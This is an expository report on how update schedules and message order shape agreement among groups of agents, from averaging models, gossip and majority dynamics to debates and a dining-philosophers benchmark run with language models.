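# How update schedules and message order shape agreement in groups of agents

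## What is an update schedule, and what counts as consensus?

When several people or machines work on the same question and can read one another's answers, they usually revise their own. Examples include juries, panels of forecasters, networks of sensors that must settle on one reading, and groups of language models that exchange answers before giving a final one. An update schedule is the rule that determines which member of the group acts when, and which messages that member has received by then. The schedule can change whether the group agrees and what it agrees on, even though it holds no information about the question. This is why researchers in distributed computing, economics, social psychology and AI have studied it.

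An *agent* is anything that holds an answer and can revise it, such as a juror, a sensor, or a program that calls a language model. Its *state* is its current answer plus whatever it remembers. A *message* is what it passes to others, usually its answer with some reasons. An *update rule* turns an agent's state and the messages it has received into a new state. Two examples are averaging your estimate with your neighbours' and copying the majority. For a language model, the rule is the model together with its instructions. A *round* is a period in which every agent acts once.

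The notation in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of debates between language models, puts these pieces together. In round 1 each agent $i$ answers the question $x$ alone. From round 2 on, leaving aside a prompt about how the agents relate to each other, its response is

$$z_i^{(t)} = \text{LLM}_i\left(x,\; H_i^{(t-1)},\; Z_{-i}^{(t-1)}\right)$$

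where $H_i^{(t-1)}$ is the agent's own dialogue history and $Z_{-i}^{(t-1)}$ is the set of responses that all the other agents gave in the previous round. The schedule sits in the superscript of that last term. It reads $t-1$ for every other agent, so nobody sees anything from the current round. Change it to $t$ for the agents that have already spoken this round, and the same models with the same instructions are running on a different schedule.

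### Three schedules

In a *synchronous update*, all agents act in the same round, and each sees only what the others said in earlier rounds. In a sealed vote, for example, committee members fill in their ballots, the chair reads out the result, and they vote again if there is no decision. How fast each member writes doesn't matter. A computer program can call its agents one after another and the update is still synchronous, as long as each agent sees only last round's answers. A synchronous schedule does need a *barrier*, a point at which the system waits for every expected message before any agent continues. In the debates in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), for example, three agents talk for five rounds, and a new round begins only after every agent has completed the previous one.

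In a *sequential update*, agents act one at a time, and each sees everything said before its turn, as in a meeting that goes round the table. Papers on language models often call this "round-robin". Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran both kinds of debate on the same 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In their round-robin version, the third model to answer had read two verdicts from that round before giving its own.

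Agents that speak in turn make fewer independent contributions than agents that speak simultaneously. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran sequential debates with three agents and four rounds, for a total of twelve contributions. Only the first came from an agent that had not read any of the others. A synchronous debate of the same size would have three such contributions.

In an *asynchronous update*, agents act at their own times, on messages that may be late or out of order. In an email thread, for example, two people might answer the same question within a minute, neither having seen the other's reply. A third comes back from lunch, replies to a message from the morning, and reopens a point that everyone else thought was closed. Language models do not work this way by default. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes their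 usual cycle as reading, thinking, then replying or calling a tool, and presents a framework that lets a model take in new input while it is still reasoning. In *Time to Talk* (2025), a language model joined human players in the party game Mafia, over a group chat where anyone could post at any moment. The model had to decide when to speak as well as what to say, so the agents set part of the schedule themselves.

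### Three things called "order"

*Speaking order* is the order in which agents produce their answers. An agent may not have received every earlier answer by the time it acts. For example, the fifth person to write on an email thread may have read only two of the four earlier messages. *Reading order* is the order in which finished messages appear in the text an agent reads. The schedule covers who acts when and which messages have reached them by then. It does not cover reading order, so a designer can shuffle the messages in an agent's prompt without changing the schedule.

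For some agents reading order is irrelevant. A sensor that averages gets the same result from 3 and 5 as from 5 and 3. A language model, though, takes in its messages as one piece of text, and something has to come first in it. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) includes a prompt template for debate rounds that makes this easy to see. The problem comes at the top, then the agent's own previous reasoning, then a block of responses from its peers, then the instructions. (The instructions tell the model to rederive the key steps before reading its peers. By that point in the text the peers' responses already stand above.)

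Even in a synchronous round, agents read each other's messages in some order. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, studied debates where all agents exchange views at once and found that viewpoints placed later in the sequence had more influence on the outcome. Xu and colleagues treat this as a different effect from the one they measured, and the distinction seems right, because rearranging finished viewpoints changes only the order in which a model reads them, while changing who speaks first also changes what the later speakers write.

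### Two agents that copy each other

The smallest case in which the schedule alone determines the outcome has two agents and one rule. Agent 1 starts with answer A and agent 2 with answer B. Whenever an agent acts, it replaces its own answer with the latest one it has received from the other.

Suppose agent 1 starts with answer A, agent 2 starts with answer B, and each copies the other's answer when it updates. In synchronous rounds, each copies the other's previous answer, so they swap answers every round and never agree. If they update one at a time, they agree after the first update, on B if agent 1 goes first and on A if agent 2 does.

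Now suppose that at each tick of a clock each agent wakes up with probability $p$, independently of the other, where $0 < p < 1$. If both wake, they swap answers. If neither does, nothing happens. If exactly one wakes, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, it copies the other and they agree from then on. Each agent is equally likely to be the one that woke alone, so the final answer is equally likely to be A or B, whatever the value of $p$. Agreement takes $1/(2p(1-p))$ ticks on average, which is 2 ticks for $p = 0.5$ and about 50 for $p = 0.99$, where the agents are nearly synchronous and swap on most ticks.

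Message delays can affect which option agents choose, in ways that speaking order alone does not capture. If the agents act in the order 1, 2, 1, agent 1 first takes B, as before, but its new message is delayed. Agent 2 has received only agent 1's original A when it acts, so it takes A. The delayed message then arrives, and agent 1 acts again, sees agent 2's A, and takes A.

| Schedule | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Result |
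|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | A, B | B, A | A, B | B, A | Swapping forever |
| Sequential, in the order 1, 2, 1 | A, B | B, B | B, B | B, B | Consensus on B |
| Sequential, in the order 2, 1, 2 | A, B | A, A | A, A | A, A | Consensus on A |
| Asynchronous, in the order 1, 2, 1, one message late | A, B | B, B | B, A | A, A | Consensus on A |

The second and fourth rows have the same speaking order and opposite results. One delayed message is the whole difference.

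The effect of moving first depends on whether the agents already have answers. Both copying agents do, so the first to move gives up its own answer for the other's. In a round-robin debate, the first speaker has no earlier answer to copy and is the only agent that all the others read. Xu and colleagues found that speaking first was an advantage in that setting.

Real language models also change their answers much less readily than the copying pair. In the debates of *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), participants finished on the option they had started with in 92.2–96.6% of cases, depending on the setting. But Gu, Wang and colleagues report in *Analyze–Compose–Execute* that, in extreme cases, debating models relied so heavily on each other's answers that they fell into "an endless loop of response swapping" and never converged.

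### Agreement, stable agreement and correct agreement

Agents *agree* at a given moment if they all hold the same answer. Their agreement is *stable* if they then keep that answer, and *correct* if the answer is true. In this report, *consensus* always means stable agreement, whether or not it is correct. In the last row of the table, the two agents' agreement after step 1 is not consensus, because an agent acts on an old message in step 2 and they disagree again.

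Experiments with debating language models mostly test for momentary consensus. Sachdeva and van Nuenen stopped each debate as soon as the models gave the same verdict, or after four rounds without agreement. Stopping early is a sensible way to save money, but it leaves unknown whether the models would have kept their verdict for one more round.

Many systems don't require all their agents to agree. With three agents, for example, a majority vote can settle the answer while one remains unpersuaded. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 papers on debate between language models. Among the 97 designs with an explicit procedure for reaching a final answer, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required all agents to converge.

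A group can reach consensus on a wrong answer. In the debates that Xu and colleagues ran, 99.9% ended with a majority in the final round, but the majority's answer was correct about two-thirds of the time. The moral dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers can measure only agreement on them.

To find out how a group arrived at a wrong answer, we need to know what its members would have said alone. An agent's *private signal* is the evidence it holds before it sees what others did. The *independent baseline* is the set of answers the same agents give when they see no one else's. Xu and colleagues collected a baseline for every model they used, because earlier speakers may already have influenced anything an agent says in a debate.

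*Herding* means that agents shift away from what they would have chosen alone and toward what others chose. This can help, as when a badly informed agent moves toward a well-informed one. An *information cascade* is stricter, because agents follow earlier choices whatever their private signals, so new choices reveal nothing. Ten agents in a cascade may provide no more evidence than the first two did, even if they all reason correctly.

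An *error cascade* is the spread of an early wrong answer through agents who would have answered correctly alone. Suppose three agents answer a question in turn and all get it wrong. If only one of them is wrong in the independent baseline, where each answers alone, the early mistake has spread. If all three are wrong in the baseline too, there was no error cascade.

### Where a designer picks the schedule

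The choice of update schedule can look minor. In ChatEval, several language-model agents discuss the quality of a text before they score it. Motger and colleagues describe its variants using three agents, Alice, Bob and Carol. In the "one-by-one" version, the program calls the agents in that order and adds each response to a shared history before it calls the next. In the "simultaneous-talk" version, the program holds the responses in a buffer until all three agents have answered, then shares them. Both versions have the same agents, models and connections between agents.

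In code, the difference between a sequential and a synchronous schedule can be whether one line is inside a loop or just after it. A programmer who adds each reply to the transcript as it arrives, because that is easiest, has chosen a sequential schedule in which Alice always goes first. One who buffers the replies still has to join them into a single text, and joining them in list order puts Carol last in everything Alice and Bob read. A programmer who saves time by not waiting for slow replies has removed the barrier and made the schedule asynchronous.

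When designers do give a reason for their schedule, it may have little to do with agreement. *CortexDebate* (2025) uses parallel rounds for speed, since in a sequential debate each agent has to wait for the ones before it. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the debate procedure that many later papers build on. Each agent first answers alone, then spends several rounds reading and critiquing all the other responses and updating its own. This procedure is synchronous, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its implementation keeps every agent in a fixed position, so it also has a reading order.

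Motger and colleagues counted 151 debate designs in 141 papers. Of these designs, 47.0% were simultaneous, 42.4% sequential and 8.0% mixed. They found that researchers using sequential designs rarely controlled the order of the agents, and judged that the field settled on its usual pattern of interaction "by convention rather than through systematic comparison".

Who speaks first matters much more in some tasks than in others. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), where agents debate whether a text is relevant to a search query, swapping the agent that opened the debate changed 22 of 676 labels. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 took turns on the moral dilemmas, they agreed within the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, and about 40% if GPT-4.1 did.

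## How does the order of updates change what averaging agents agree on?

The two copying agents replaced their whole answer whenever they acted, so they always ended up agreeing on one of their starting answers. Agents that average replace only part of theirs, and the schedule determines how much each starting opinion contributes to the final one. It is often possible to calculate exactly what opinion the group will agree on and how much it shifts when the order of updates changes.

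### Averaging all at once

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model in 1974. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes the problem he had in mind, in which each expert on a panel holds a probability distribution over the outcomes of an experiment, and the panel wants a single distribution to represent them all. In DeGroot's procedure, each expert repeatedly replaces their distribution with a weighted average of the distributions of people they trust. The panel needs no chair, and no expert has to know what the whole panel thinks.

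For opinions that are single numbers, write the $n$ opinions at time $t$ as a vector $x(t)$. The update is

$$x(t+1) = W\,x(t)$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s opinion. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Every agent works from the same $x(t)$, so this is a synchronous schedule.

Two conditions together guarantee consensus, and Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, set them out. The network must be *strongly connected*, meaning that influence can travel along some path from any agent to any other. It must also be *aperiodic*, meaning that the lengths of its closed loops have no common divisor above 1. In a strongly connected network, one agent that gives some weight to its own opinion is enough for that. (The copying pair fails here, because its only loop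 has length 2.) All opinions then converge to

$$c = \sum_i \pi_i\, x_i(0), \qquad \text{where } \pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i W_{ij} \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i \pi_i = 1.$$

The number $\pi_i$ measures agent $i$'s influence, which is high if influential agents give agent $i$ a lot of weight. The limit is this weighted mean because, by the definition of $\pi$, each round leaves the sum $\sum_i \pi_i x_i$ unchanged, and once everyone holds the same opinion, the sum equals that opinion. The same argument works for other schedules, provided there is a quantity that the updates do not change.

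The speed of agreement depends on $\lambda_2$, the eigenvalue of $W$ with the second-largest absolute value. In the long run, disagreement halves about every $\ln 2 / (-\ln|\lambda_2|)$ rounds, which is 1 round for $|\lambda_2| = 0.5$ and 6.6 rounds for $|\lambda_2| = 0.9$.

### Averaging in turn

Suppose each agent sees all $n$ opinions, including its own, and replaces its opinion with their unweighted mean. If the agents update synchronously, they all compute the same number and agree after one round. For example, three agents that start at 0, 0 and 1 agree on 1/3.

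If the same three agents take turns, in the order 1, 2, 3, they end up somewhere else:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.593 |
| After round 2 | 0.457 | 0.498 | 0.516 |
| After round 3 | 0.490 | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent 3's starting opinion now has a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/3. In general, the $k$-th agent to update has the weight

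$$\frac{k}{1+2+\dots+n} = \frac{2k}{n(n+1)}.$$

To prove this, line the agents up in a queue, with the next to update at the front, and call their current opinions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from front to back. Count the front opinion once, the second twice, and so on, which gives the sum $S = \sum_k k\,x_k$. When the front agent updates, it takes the mean of all the opinions and goes to the back of the queue, where its opinion counts $n$ times. Everyone else moves up a place and counts once less. The new sum is

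$$S' = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (k-1)\,x_k + n \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k = \sum_{k=1}^{n} k\,x_k = S.$$

So $S$ never changes. At a consensus $c$ it equals $c\,(1+2+\dots+n)$, and dividing gives the weights.

This shows where the agents end up if they agree, but not that they will agree. *On the Solution of Linear Mean Recurrences* (Borwein, Borwein and Sims, 2014) proves convergence for a sequence in which each new term is the mean of the last $m$ terms. The agents' opinions form such a sequence with $m = n$, because the opinions they currently hold are always the $n$ most recent ones. Substituting an assumed limit $L$ into the recurrence gives only $L = L$, which doesn't determine the limit. The convergence proof uses the fact that the largest of the last $m$ terms can never rise and the smallest can never fall. The gap between them must shrink to zero, because a mean of unequal numbers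 lies strictly between the largest and the smallest.

The last agent to update counts most because its starting opinion goes into the most averages before being overwritten. Agent 1's starting opinion goes into only one average, its own. Agent 2's goes into two, and the last agent's goes into all $n$. Each average adds the same amount of weight to the opinion, so the agents' weights are in the ratio 1, 2, 3 and so on. With ten agents, the last has 18% of the total weight and the first has 2%. In the debates that Xu and colleagues ran, the first speaker had the advantage instead.

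The size of the effect depends on how far agents move at each update. Borwein and colleagues also solve the case of unequal weights. If each agent keeps a weight $s$ on its own opinion and spreads the rest evenly over the others, their formula gives the last agent exactly $1/s$ times the influence of the first. At $s = 0.8$, the last agent has only 1.25 times the first's influence. Agents that move less at each update take longer to agree, but the order in which they update matters much less.

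### Late messages and chance meetings

A delayed message can undo the effect of taking turns. In a simple example, agent 1 starts at 0, agent 2 starts at 1, and each moves to the midpoint between them when it acts. If they take turns and agent 1 goes first, they converge to 2/3. But if agent 1's new opinion reaches agent 2 late, agent 2 averages its own 1 with agent 1's old 0. Both agents are then at 1/2 and stay there, just as if they had updated simultaneously.

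Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1986) worked out how much delay averaging can tolerate when processors work on one optimisation problem at different speeds and combine their results using weighted averages. Their main assumptions are that every message arrives within some fixed time, that linked processors send messages at least once in every period of some fixed length, and that the weights never fall below some positive number. Every processor doing calculations must also be able to influence every other processor, directly or through others. If the processors then stop adding new results and only average, they converge to a common value, and the gap between them shrinks geometrically. Each processor doing calculations has a certain minimum influence on that value.

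The proof treats messages in transit as part of the system's state. Each message is like an extra agent that holds one number until delivery, so averaging with delays becomes ordinary averaging on a larger network. This works because bounded delays allow only a bounded number of messages in transit. The result guarantees agreement but doesn't determine the value agents agree on. Tsitsiklis and colleagues point out that the weights behind that value depend on exactly when messages were sent and received, which is generally unknown.

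Under some schedules, the order of updates doesn't affect the value agents agree on. In *Randomized Gossip Algorithms*, Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues (2006) consider sensors that measure the same temperature with independent errors of equal size, so the plain mean of the readings is the best estimate. At random times, a sensor wakes up and contacts a random neighbour, and both replace their values with the average of the two. This keeps the sum of the two values the same, so the mean of the whole network doesn't change either. Sensors that start at 0, 0 and 1 approach 1/3 whatever order they meet in, and the order affects only how long this takes.

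Averaging in pairs preserves the group's mean only if both agents update. Suppose three agents start at 0, 0 and 1. An agent at 0 meets the agent at 1 and moves to 1/2, but its reply is lost, so the other agent stays at 1. The three opinions now add up to 1.5 instead of 1, and the group ends at 1/2 instead of 1/3 even if every later exchange succeeds. Shi, Johansson and Johansson (2012) show in *Randomized Gossip Algorithm with Unreliable Communication* that a group with an odd number of agents keeps its mean with probability 1 if the two directions of an exchange always succeed or fail together. If they fail independently, that probability is 0 for almost all starting values.

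### When only the reader moves

Reading a post doesn't change its author's mind, so in most conversations updates go one way. Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2022) analyse this case in *The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics*. Each agent has a clock that rings at random times, independently of the others, and when it rings the agent adopts the average of its neighbours' opinions. The agents reach consensus on any finite, strongly connected network, including periodic networks where synchronous agents would swap opinions forever. But no weighted average of their opinions stays constant from one update to the next, and the final opinion is random, with an expected value equal to DeGroot's weighted mean.

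If one of the agents at 0, 0 and 1 is picked at random at each step and moves to the mean of all three, the final opinion averages 1/3 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The final opinion varies much less in larger groups. For 100 agents, half at 0 and half at 1, the standard deviation is 0.05 around a mean of 0.5. With a fixed order, the gap from the starting mean doesn't shrink with group size in this way. If the 50 agents at 1 always update after the 50 at 0, the group ends at about 0.75. For a designer who wants something close to the plain mean and can't have synchronous rounds, picking the next agent at random is a simple fix.

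The fix needs a network in which no agent has a large share of the links. When opinions lie between 0 and 1, Elboim and colleagues show that the variance of the final opinion is at most the largest number of neighbours any agent has, divided by the number of links. If all $n$ agents have equally many neighbours, this bound is $2/n$. In a star, where one hub connects to everyone else, the bound is 1, which is too large to be informative. Suppose the hub starts at 1 and a large number of other agents start at 0. Until the hub first updates, each other agent that updates copies the hub's opinion of 1. The hub then takes the average of the others' opinions, and the group settles close to that value. The final opinion is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it depends almost entirely on how long the hub waited to update.

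Speaking to many agents at once has a similar effect. In broadcast gossip, one agent at a time sends out its opinion and all its neighbours move part of the way toward it. Suppose they move halfway, and the agents start again from 0, 0 and 1. The agent at 1 then has more influence if it broadcasts first. The others jump to 1/2, so the group can't agree on anything below 1/2. If it broadcasts last, the other two have already pulled it down to 1/4, so the group can't agree on anything above 1/4.

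*Broadcast Gossip Algorithms for Consensus on Strongly Connected Digraphs* (2012) explains that when agents broadcast at random over two-way links, the value they agree on equals the mean of their starting values in expectation, but not in any particular run. It corrects this by giving each agent a second "companion" number that tracks what the updates add or remove, and in simulations this brought every run back to the mean. Without such tracking, adding agents may not help, since *Broadcast gossip averaging algorithms* (2010) reports that when every agent hears all the others, the error does not vanish as the group grows.

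### Do language models average?

All of this assumes that agents actually average. Yazici and colleagues tested this on networks of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. They instructed each agent to put 80% or 60% of the weight on its own opinion and to split the rest equally among its neighbours. Another model then scored every message on a scale from "against" to "for".

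The time for disagreement to halve closely followed the $\lambda_2$ formula from DeGroot's model, but the model predicted the final opinions poorly. When these were sorted into for, neutral and against, its predictions were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted towards favouring it. The starting opinions mattered little compared with the language model's own bias on the topic.

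Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied single updates in eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters). Each model estimated how likely a claim was to be true, read one peer's estimate, and then gave a new one. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new estimates fell outside the range between the two earlier ones, which cannot happen with averaging. Part of this is drift that also occurs without a peer. Measured against that drift, the share is 4% to 38%. Some updates moved away from the peer's estimate. In synchronous groups of twelve, averaging predicted the next step reasonably well but mispredicted where the group ended up, because small drifts in the same direction add up.

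These results suggest that the position effect is weaker for language models. The weights $2k/(n(n+1))$ apply to starting opinions, so they matter little if the end point hardly depends on those opinions. This is an inference, because neither study varied the order of updates. It applies best to questions where a model has a strong leaning of its own. Where it has none, its answer has to come from its peers, and the schedule could matter more.

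### Fifty agents and a clock

In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) asked fifty agents to estimate the time of day at which an unnamed event peaked. The event had no true time, so each agent could rely only on a private hint given at the start and its peers' estimates. The agents formed a ring, and each saw the estimates of the five or seven nearest agents on either side. Around the ring, the hints went once around the clock, with neighbours' hints about 29 minutes apart. In each synchronous round, the agents were told to give equal weight to their own last estimate and to their neighbours', and to treat the clock as a circle, so that 23:50 and 00:10 are 20 minutes apart.

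With GPT-5-mini at low or medium reasoning effort, all 20 panels stayed in what the researchers call a *twisted* configuration, in which every agent was close to its neighbours but the panel covered all 24 hours. On a scale where 1 means that all fifty agents agree and 0 means that their estimates cancel out around the clock, the panels averaged about 0.01. An observer who compared only neighbours would have mistaken this stable state for consensus.

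Averaging theory explains this well. If the estimates are evenly spaced around the clock, each agent has as many neighbours ahead of it as behind it, so their average is the time it already holds and it doesn't move. This can't happen on a straight line, because the agent with the highest opinion has neighbours only below it and moves down. *Synchronization on the circle* (Sarlette and Sepulchre, 2009) traces the difference to convexity. Averages on a line stay inside the range of the opinions and shrink it, but on a circle that argument holds only if all agents start within the same half, here a span of less than 12 hours. The models also roughly followed their instructions. Following them exactly would move an agent 0.5 of the way toward its neighbours' average, and the fitted values were 0.47 at low effort and 0.49 at medium effort.

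The averaging account fits poorly at minimal effort, where the fitted value was 0.22 and averaging explained only about 9% of the variation in how agents moved. Hirota and colleagues added random noise and occasional copying to the averaging model and used it to predict the outcome in 22 experimental conditions. The extended model got 11 right, while always guessing "twisted" would have got 10, and it was wrong in every condition where the panel agreed.

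When the researchers rewired the ring, giving each agent the same number of peers but choosing them at random from the whole panel, all 25 panels converged on a common time. This fits the theory too, since randomly chosen peers no longer balance each other. But the GPT-5-mini panels among the 25 ran at minimal effort, so they differed from the twisted panels in more than their wiring. The result also limits the claim in Dhayalkar's title. The network had little influence on groups' average final opinion in Dhayalkar's experiments, but it can still determine whether a group agrees at all.

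The starting arrangement probably helped produce the twist, since the hints already formed one. In a follow-up, Hirota and colleagues shuffled the hints among the agents, but both medium-effort panels still ended up twisted, in opposite directions. Two runs are too few to say how often this happens.

Every panel updated synchronously, so the study doesn't show what another schedule would have done. If the spacing is perfectly even, no agent moves when it updates, so taking turns would preserve the twist just as well. Changing whom the agents listen to is more promising. In one remedy that Sarlette and Sepulchre describe for agents on a circle, each agent randomly uses or discards what its neighbours send, so that the two sides stop cancelling out.

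## Why can agents that act at the same moment oscillate or deadlock?

Suppose four agents sit in a ring and hold the answers A, B, A, B. Each agent adopts its two neighbours' answer if they agree, and keeps its own if they differ. Agent 1 holds A between two Bs, so it switches to B. Agent 2 holds B between two As, so it switches to A. In a synchronous round all four switch, and the ring reads B, A, B, A. In the next round they all switch back, and the cycle repeats forever, as it did with the two agents that copied each other.

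If the agents update one at a time, the ring settles. If agent 1 goes first, it switches to B. Agents 2 and 4 then each have one neighbour holding A and one holding B, so they keep B. Agent 3, the only one still holding A, switches on its turn. The group agrees on B whatever order the other three act in. If agent 2 or agent 4 goes first, the group agrees on A by the same steps. The group always agrees on the letter that the first agent to update did not originally hold.

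Each switch in the synchronous ring would have made sense if the neighbours had not changed, but every agent reacts to a situation that the others are changing at the same moment. This can lead to oscillation or to *deadlock*, in which each agent holds on to something that another needs and none can continue.

### An energy that can only fall

Taking turns works because every switch lowers the number of links whose two ends disagree. An agent switches only if more of its neighbours disagree with it than agree. If $d$ disagree and $a$ agree, then after the switch $a$ of its links are in disagreement instead of $d$, and no other link has changed, so the count falls by $d-a$, which is at least 1. The count can't fall below zero, so the group can never make more switches than it has links. In the ring of four, the count goes from 4 to 2 to 0.

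Physicists call a quantity like this an *energy*. John Hopfield used one in 1982 for a model of memory, which *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* describes. Each neuron $i$ is either firing ($x_i = 1$) or silent ($x_i = -1$), and neurons $i$ and $j$ influence each other with strength $J_{ij}$. At each step one randomly chosen neuron takes the sign of the total influence on it, and this never raises

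$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} x_i J_{ij} x_j.$$

For majority voting, where $J_{ij}$ is 1 for linked agents and 0 otherwise, $E$ is twice the number of disagreeing links minus the total number of links, so it rises and falls with the number of disagreeing links. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) extends the argument to agents that need more support to adopt an answer than to keep it, or the reverse, as long as no agent would undo its own switch while its neighbours kept their answers.

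In a synchronous round the count can fail to fall, because both ends of a link may switch at once and go on disagreeing. A different energy still works, one that compares each agent's answer now with its neighbours' answers a round earlier. Write the answers as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $a_{ij} = 1$ if agents $i$ and $j$ are linked. Give every agent with an even number of neighbours a link to itself as well, which settles ties in favour of its own answer. Each new answer $x_i(t+1)$ is then the sign of $h_i(t) = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j(t)$, which is never zero. Define

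$$E(t) = -\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,x_i(t)\,x_j(t-1).$$

Because influence is symmetric ($a_{ij} = a_{ji}$), the change over one round is

$$E(t+1) - E(t) = -\sum_i \big(x_i(t+1) - x_i(t-1)\big)\,h_i(t).$$

An agent whose new answer matches its answer from two rounds ago adds nothing to the sum. Any other agent adds a positive amount, since its new answer has the same sign as $h_i(t)$. So $E$ keeps falling until every agent's answer matches its answer from two rounds before, and from then on the group either stays fixed or alternates between two states. *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata* (2017) credits this result to Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos and, independently, to Poljak and Sůra. *Local Certification of Majority Dynamics* (Maldonado, Montealegre and colleagues, 2023) notes that this takes at most as many rounds as there are links.

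Sequential updating guarantees that agents eventually stop switching, but not that they reach consensus. If the ring of four starts at A, A, B, B, every agent has one neighbour at A and one at B, so no agent ever switches under any schedule.

Even that guarantee holds only when influence runs both ways. Suppose agent 1 copies agent 3, agent 2 copies agent 1 and agent 3 copies agent 2, starting from A, B, A. If they act in the order 1, 2, 3, they agree on A in one round. If they act in the order 3, 2, 1, the first round gives B, A, B and the second gives A, B, A again, so they flip forever even though they take turns. *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist* (2016) reports that in a synchronous group of majority followers, a single agent that follows a different rule can produce cycles of any length.

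A *block-sequential* schedule mixes the two: agents act simultaneously within a batch, and the batches run one after another. A program that calls its agents a few at a time, to stay under a limit on parallel requests, can end up with this schedule. Goles, Montealegre and colleagues (2015), in *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks*, explain that groups updated this way can fall into cycles of any length, including some longer than any polynomial in the number of agents. They prove that predicting whether a given agent will ever switch is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if only a fixed number of agents may act at once. With fully synchronous or fully sequential updates, the group settles into its final pattern quickly, so one can find the answer by running it.

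### The dispute over simulated cooperation

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put players on a square grid and had them play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round every player adopted the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors both survived indefinitely in constantly shifting patterns, and for some payoffs the share of cooperators always settled at the same level. Other biologists took this as evidence that living in a fixed territory favours cooperation.

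In Nowak and May's model, all the players updated synchronously. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran it on a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators with a single defector in the middle. With synchronous updates, they got the same symmetrical pattern. When they let at most one randomly chosen player update at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened from any starting grid with at least one defector. They argued that few real populations have a clock that makes everyone act at once, so the surviving cooperators might be a product of the simulation.

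The symmetry of the original pattern supports their suspicion. The starting grid looks the same from all four sides, and it stays that way if every agent applies the same fixed rule at once. Having agents take turns in random order can make the sides differ.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators can also survive under asynchronous updating, for a range of payoffs. The two findings are compatible because how well territory protects cooperators depends on both the payoffs and the update schedule, so a collapse at one setting is little evidence of what happens at others.

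Huberman and Glance also tried a version in which players updated one at a time but judged each other by old scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. This suggests that part of the effect of synchronous rounds comes from acting on outdated information, which can happen even when agents don't update at the same moment.

### Five philosophers and five forks

The standard example of deadlock is the *dining philosophers* problem, which Edsger Dijkstra set out in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds a fork that a neighbour needs, and nobody can eat.

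In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave groups of language models the dining philosophers problem. At each turn a philosopher could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it held, or wait. It saw the state of its own two forks and, by default, received no messages. An episode lasted up to 30 time steps. It counted as a deadlock if at any point each philosopher held exactly one fork, or if time ran out before everyone had eaten the target number of meals. The researchers also tested players that chose among the legal actions at random.

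| Player | Deadlocks, acting simultaneously | Deadlocks, acting in turn | Episodes per schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) | 30 |

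The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are wide because there were only 20 or 30 episodes. GPT-5.2 can't be distinguished from random play, and most of the differences between the models are uncertain too. Still, no model did better than chance. Random players have an advantage here because they rarely all do the same thing at once, whereas five copies of one model reading the same instructions tend to.

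Taking turns eliminated deadlock for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama, reduced it for Grok, and made no detectable difference for Claude. The action logs show that Claude failed differently, by waiting. In its deadlocked episodes, about 36% of its actions were "wait", compared with about 11% for Gemini in episodes without deadlock. No philosopher held two forks, and none released the one it had before time ran out. Grok showed a milder form of the same pattern. A sequential schedule prevents agents from all reaching for the same thing at once, but it doesn't stop an agent from choosing to wait.

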